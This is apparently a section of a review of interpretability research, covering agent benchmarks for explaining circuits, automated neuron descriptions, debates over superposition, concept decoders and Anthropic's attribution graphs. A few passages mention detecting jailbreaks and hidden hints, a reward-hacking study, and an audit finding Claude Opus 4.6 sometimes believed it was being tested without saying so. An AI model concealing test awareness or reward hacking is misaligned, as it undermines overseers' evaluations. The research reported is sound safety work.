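Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published account. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it writes to the residual stream (OV), and measured how far each swap changed the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

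distance = ½ (√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the predictions don't change. In a good grouping, each head is closer to the heads in its own group than to those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
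| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which is some evidence that the test measures shared function. But even their scores are low, and the agent's best run scored higher on three circuits. Either the agent found better groups or the test is too imprecise to rank good ones. Researchers could still use the test to choose among an agent's runs, which vary a lot. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and describe them all wrongly without lowering its score.

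### Models built with known answers

Khan and colleagues reduced the problem of memory by using small models whose mechanisms are known from how they were built. Each model begins as a short program, like the one Miller and colleagues used to compute the share of characters so far that are the letter x. Tracr compiles the program into a transformer, but the compiled weights look unlike those of a trained model. InterpBench, an existing collection, therefore contains new transformers trained to use the same circuits with more natural weights. The training penalised any contribution from parts outside the circuit.

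Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 of these circuits. They traced each of the 163 components back to the program to record its role, and sorted the roles into five types: detecting a property of a token, summarising several positions, moving content between positions, transforming each position separately, and combining signals. For example, in the benchmark's version of the letter-x model, an MLP detects each x, and an attention head averages the results over the positions so far.

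The HyVE agent writes and runs its own code. For each component, it records what it observes, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent makes another, with a limit of three. It assigns role types and describes the whole task only after studying every component.

In the letter-x model, HyVE found that the MLP's output was very different for an x than for other letters, and proposed that the MLP detects x. It then swapped the MLP's outputs for an x and another letter. The model behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had changed, which strongly supports the proposal.

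HyVE's account of the attention head was less accurate. It correctly described the head as computing a running fraction but wrongly added that the head attends more to x's than to other letters, when it attends equally to all positions so far. One of HyVE's planned tests was to ablate the head and see whether this disrupted the fraction. Ablation would disrupt it whether or not the head favours x's, so the test couldn't have caught the mistake.

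### Where the agents fail

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
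| Hypothesis follows from observation (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Planned test fits the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The first row overstates the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components transform each position separately, and an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are stricter, because two language models graded each description and the researchers kept the lower grade.

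The last two rows show where HyVE fails. With the three commercial models, it nearly always proposed a role that followed from its observations, but its tests were often indirect or incomplete, and much of its code failed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code didn't run, whereas Claude's usually did. Many of the failures were ordinary programming errors, such as mismatched array sizes, which better software might prevent. People scored the last two rows on only 17 components, and the raters agreed only moderately about the tests.

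Testing the hypothesis improved the results, but most correct answers didn't depend on it. Without the validation stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude, and by only a few points with the other two models.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but without its fixed stages. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, in 77% of cases, but did worse on the individual components. It ran a causal test in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model being studied. So an agent can describe a task correctly without learning anything about the mechanism, even when it couldn't have memorised the answer.

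### An arithmetic circuit in Llama

The models in the benchmark are much simpler than naturally trained ones, and their circuits have about two components on average. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Earlier researchers had found the circuit but hadn't worked out what every component does, so Khan and colleagues had to work out the roles of ten components by hand, using 99 sums that the model gets right.

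Four of the ten components are misleading because their outputs seem to favour the right answer under the logit lens, but removing any one of them makes little or no difference. The last MLP, for instance, has a strong answer signal, but removing it only lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 99%.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
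| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini did worst on these ten components despite having the best task score on the benchmark. It often inferred that a component helped produce the answer just because the component's output resembled it. Ten is too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that scores on small synthetic circuits predict success on real ones.

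Claude's work on head 16.1 shows how a test can correct an explanation. HyVE first proposed that the head is a main carrier of the third number, but ablating it had no effect. HyVE proposed that the head is a backup only because this first hypothesis failed. It then ablated the head together with the two stronger heads that carry the same number, and saw a further large drop in accuracy. The researchers found the same in their own tests, where removing head 16.1 after the two stronger heads cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

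### How much still depends on hand-made studies

Researchers still use people's answers to check newer automated systems. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best match to a concept, then compared the agents' choices with experts' choices. The best agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that distinguish the concept from similar ones (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). But when the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8. Agents also misread their own results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote suitable test sentences but chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

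Detailed studies can also reveal errors that a general quality score misses. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group related features in attribution graphs, which can take a person one or two hours per graph. The groups were at least as easy to interpret as those made by people. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the language model found a group for the middle step (Texas) in 97 of 100 cases. On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to show the internal structure that earlier research had found, and they might have seemed good enough without that research.

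Researchers can also use hand-made circuits to check faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered known circuits to produce pairs of the same size, then checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. In pairs made from the greater-than circuit, the worse one scored better 4% of the time when the researchers patched in activations from other prompts, and 53% of the time when they used zeros. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the worse one scored better in 13 to 24% of pairs, even with activations from other prompts. Some of these reversals are small, and closeness of probabilities and agreement on answers are different measures. But an agent that chose its circuit by this score would sometimes start with the wrong one.

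Researchers therefore still need detailed circuit studies to check agents' explanations against, at least for naturally trained models. Compiled models can provide many reliable answers, but only about simple circuits. A published study also becomes less useful as a test once language models have trained on it, so researchers need to keep producing new ones, ideally keeping them private until they have tested the agents. Some existing studies also need correcting before they can be used this way, as with the previous token head.

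When nobody has explained a behaviour before, there is no known answer to check the agents' explanation against. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested a system of agents by having it reproduce 16 published papers, but they also report new findings. For example, the system found an attention head in the language model Pythia-1B that seems to help the model report what another person believes. Removing the head cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. The system's success at reproducing papers is some reason to trust it, but readers still have to judge this new claim by its experiments.

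In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts spot a model's errors and whether repairs based on them work. This would reduce the need for answer keys, but the paper is a research plan and has no results yet. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants for now, with a person reviewing all the experiments, including failed and incomplete ones.

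## Describing every neuron or feature automatically

Researchers can also start from a model's components instead of a behaviour. They describe what each neuron or feature responds to and collect the descriptions in a catalogue. They don't have to choose a task or write prompts for it, so the catalogue may include things no researcher would have thought to look for. Coverage here means the share of components that have a description, and it is only useful to know if the descriptions are accurate.

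### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found a way to measure that accuracy automatically. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 307,000 of them. They treated each neuron in three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads passages together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description, such as "words for colours".
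2. Simulate. GPT-4 reads a passage and the description, without the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. Score. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is based on the correlation between the two:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means the description does not help predict the activations.

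A neuron that responds only to blue might have activations of 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the words "a blue door and red bricks". From the description "words for colours", GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 60/√(67.5 × 133.3), or 0.63. From "the colour blue", it would predict 10 at the second word only and score 1. Predicting 10 when the real value is 9 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. Descriptions that were too broad, like the first one, were a problem in the project, and Leo Gao, who later led the sparse-model study, was the first on the team to notice it.

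OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but most of the descriptions scored badly, according to AI Singapore's 2024 repost of OpenAI's announcement. Even by OpenAI's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

A low score could mean that a neuron has no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. There was some evidence for the second. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and more capable explainers scored higher. Scores also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised its description. But scores also depended on the model being explained, since they improved when models were trained with different activation functions.

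High scores weren't reliable either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that mention the concept in GPT-4's description, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled those concepts.

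### From neurons to features, and back

Results like these helped persuade researchers to look for better units than neurons. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. If superposition was the cause, better descriptions would not help. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, some with millions of features, and had language models label those features instead.

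The autoencoders introduced errors of their own, and some researchers kept working on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a second network.

Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. In 2020 he had helped to describe it as having several unrelated meanings. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post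 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

His experimental evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added later design improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but he didn't find neurons that combined unrelated things to save space.

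This would explain why older image models do poorly in other studies. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the main directions of variation in its activations work better. AlexNet predates the improvements Cammarata credits, so the result is only weak evidence about newer networks.

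### One main job

Cammarata's claim about language models concerns "poles" rather than whole neurons. In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream *x* and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation *a* can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the stream. Each sign of *a* is called a pole, and the two poles can have different functions.

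In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have a few minor, related uses. He estimated that roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its seemingly unrelated activations often came from detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata warns against taking the number too precisely and says he included one mainly because early readers felt lost without it.

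It also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs, but Cammarata sees one job that grew, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. He cares more about why the meanings share a neuron than about the count. If they grew out of one another, a researcher who knows the main one has a decent chance of guessing the rest, whereas under superposition the combination would be arbitrary.

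### The study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few experts, which are small MLPs, from a large set. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

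If the loss had been 2.0, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. This average change is small, but it can hide larger changes on harder predictions, since so much of the loss comes from easy ones. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, similarly argued that a sparse autoencoder that missed half or even 90% of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations instead of substituting a reconstruction, but the same caution applies. Their result is also about how many neurons a model needs, and a model could need only a few without anyone understanding what they do.

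In the second test, which looked at neurons' jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Grouping by connections is more informative than grouping the texts that activate a neuron, because texts that look unrelated may activate it by the same route. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode.

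AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, though. If the description says that a neuron detects Colorado, the model can easily reject a passage about knitting, but it might wrongly accept one about Utah.

Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how a description would perform on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely strongly active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage in 1,000, and the model classifies both active and inactive passages with 95% accuracy. Out of 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones, but also 4,995 inactive ones. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

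The next test is closer to the simulation step in Bills and colleagues' method, but it measures the effect on the model instead of a correlation. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, put in activations that a model had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The answer was 73%, as a proportion of the most damage that could be restored. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, 73% would mean restoring about 0.0058, or 58% of the full damage. (These losses are invented for illustration.)

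The simulation applies to a neuron's strong activations, which have most of the causal effect and are the easiest to describe. It also covers one neuron at a time, so it shows little about the combined effect of errors if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons together in their addition network, but they had exact formulas for those neurons.

In a final test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, because a vague or accidental pattern would be unlikely to work so well on new text. The test wouldn't reveal other inputs that activate the same neurons.

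Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It publishes studies such as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) on the same website where it sells Silico, its interpretability product. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that during those talks Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

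### Objections and outside tests

The most detailed outside test so far is by inneratom-ai, who measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found the number of neurons it needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share shrank, so the number needed per token rose in every family of ordinary (non-expert) models:

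| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also reexamined the figure for Qwen3.6. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched, and when its neurons are counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still a small share, so the original result holds in a weaker form.

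The router may also account for some of the apparent cleanness. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens sent to that expert, so it can look selective because the router has already filtered its input. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They hadn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They asked Goodfire for criticism and plan to test the 90% claim next.

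Another concern is which texts the descriptions were tested on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but asks for results on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. The post also suggests that a person should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Explaining that a neuron is active on the word "Colorado" in a sentence about Colorado wouldn't meet this standard.

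MIT Technology Review also collected reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors, called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

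Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts poles whose main function a person can name. ARC's standard, as in AlgZoo, requires using the model's weights to derive what it gets right and wrong, and a list of named neurons is far from enough for that.

Independent work supports the narrower claim that neurons are legible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In a second post, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

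Neurons and features may both be useful. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need another method for the residual stream that connects them.

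Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) They want researchers to test each finding against specific alternatives. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline, and anyone labelling neurons or features needs a similar comparison.

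### Training an assistant to answer questions

In December 2025 the research organisation Transluce proposed training an AI assistant to answer questions about a model from its activations, rather than giving researchers a catalogue of descriptions to search. In this system, called a predictive concept decoder, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder then takes the list and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. The decoder gets information about the activations only through the list, which a person can also read.

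The two parts first train on a large amount of web text, with the target of predicting what the model will output. They then train on questions about the model's behaviour. If *h* stands for the activations, *E* for the encoder, *q* for the question and *y* for the correct answer, the training raises

log P(y | q, E(h))

so the encoder learns to list whatever helps the decoder predict the model.

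As the training data grew, the concepts scored higher on interpretability and the answers improved. The system could detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), secret hints in a prompt, and concepts that researchers had planted in the model. It could also report what the model had inferred about the user.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the developers, sees this as a way past the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. He plans to give an assistant a task such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons that turn a behaviour on and off, which it can do well only by learning something important about a model's internal structure. With enough data, the assistant should come to understand that model better than people do. A bottleneck, or a reward for helping people make correct predictions, would then put its knowledge into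 a form people can use. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition, and would happily replace the list of features with something more structured, such as logical formulas.

The approach scales well, and people can check many of its answers against what the model does. But an assistant can predict a behaviour correctly without identifying its cause. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right, the prompt contained a hint, and the assistant's list includes "hint in the prompt". If models in the training data usually relied on hints, the assistant may answer that this one did too, even if it didn't use the hint. Training would reward that answer whenever it happened to be right. The list shows what information the decoder had, but not how the decoder or the original model used it.

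A researcher could test the answer by removing the hint concept from the model's activations and checking whether the solution changes. An assistant trained to predict the effects of interventions, as Steinhardt suggests, would be more likely to learn causes. But it would be most reliable on the kinds of intervention it was trained on, and researchers would still have to verify that the concepts' labels were accurate.

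Anthropic has a related method with the same weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported their findings with independent methods.

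### From descriptions to a computation

Even a perfect description of what activates each neuron would leave open how the model produces a behaviour. Imagine that one neuron, *A*, is active on "not" and another, *B*, on words of praise. Both have an activation of 1 on "not good". A later neuron that detects approval might compute either of these:

ReLU(B − 2A) = 0

ReLU(B + A) = 2

The model correctly treats "not good" as lacking approval in the first case, but as strong approval in the second. The descriptions of *A* and *B* are the same in both cases because the difference is in how the later neuron combines *A* and *B*.

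A description can also omit what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so someone searching the catalogue for what made the model answer "John" would probably miss it.

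Adding a description of each neuron's output helps, and so does tracing its connections, which is how Tigges and colleagues found their modes. But some computations are spread across neurons. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, several neurons work together to compare the years. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Neuron catalogues also leave out attention heads.

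The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so even if every neuron had an accurate description, a researcher would have about 286,000 descriptions to read for a single token of output.

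## Tracing a large model's computation on one prompt

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to avoid most of this reading. They choose one prompt and one output token, then trace only the features that contributed to that token to produce an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. A graph explains less than a circuit worked out by hand, but a researcher can make one for any short prompt without first building a dataset. When the method works, the researcher can usually understand the overall picture within an hour or two.

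### A substitute for the MLPs

The method needs a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

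a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), for all layers k up to ℓ

Here *x* is the residual stream, *a* holds the feature activations and *ŷ* is the predicted MLP output. *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As in a sparse autoencoder, training keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

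The substitute is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones.

For a particular prompt, they therefore correct the substitute. At each layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the real model's values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the substitute reaches the answer in the same way as the model.

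### From features to a graph

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where *aₛ* is the activation of feature *s*, and *w* is the total weight of all direct routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the attention heads. If *s* has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of *t*. All such contributions add up to the whole input of *t*. Unlike edge attribution patching, this calculation doesn't need a matching prompt.

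The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, because the method can't trace where the errors came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the connections, rescales those entering each node to add up to 1, and sums over paths of every length:

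B = A + A² + A³ + …

*B* gives each node's total influence, direct and indirect, on every other node. With the default settings, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the connections. The result can still have hundreds of nodes.

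In the last step, people label the features and group those with the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers group them because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. To test the resulting diagram, they change a group's activations in the real model. *Circuit Tracing* reports that reversing the features for "Group" changed the most likely completion from "DAG" to "ADA", which fits the idea that they supply the G.

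Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They didn't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain. They deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features marking that a prompt is about maths.

### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It is stricter because errors build up along a path. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors and the output is three steps from the prompt, completeness is 0.8 and the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

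The researchers compared cross-layer transcoders with the simpler approach of training a separate transcoder for each layer. These figures come from individual prompts:

| Measure | Cross-layer | Separate for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length (a different prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Shorter paths are easier to read but can misrepresent the model. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. If the model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism.

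Pruning also lowers the scores. A graph for another acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graph is true of the original model, which neither score measures, by ablating features in the model and checking the effects on later features. The influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. They also made the same changes in the model and the corrected substitute. One layer later, the results pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on nearby layers than for its effects many layers later.

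### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then fed into others at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". So the model had candidate endings before it wrote any of the second line, which the researchers describe as planning.

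To test this, they changed the features at the line break in the real model, kept the words up to "starving", and measured the probability of each ending. The results appear in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
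| Suppress the rhyme sound and add an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

The last row is the most convincing because the new endings are still animals but fit the rhyme the researchers added. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the ending was affected only if they did so at the line break.

The planned word also influences the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to follow "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

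These experiments are good evidence that the features can control how a line ends, but weaker evidence of how much they normally affect it, because the researchers suppressed the features by setting them to minus ten times their usual value. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

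### Adding two numbers

For 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths. One determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Another adds something near 36 to something near 60 to estimate a sum of about 92. Together, these results give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku produced an explanation of the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. This account therefore describes only a rough division of labour, unlike the formula for the modular-addition network.

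The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A researcher who studied only a dataset of sums would not have found this use.

### How often the method works

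Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published examples come from the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method fails:

- The reasoning doesn't come down to a single token. A graph explains one token, but a model's reasoning may run over several paragraphs.
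- The prompt is long. The researchers hadn't made the method work beyond about a hundred tokens.
- The model takes many internal steps. Tracing loses information at each step, and the graph becomes harder to read.
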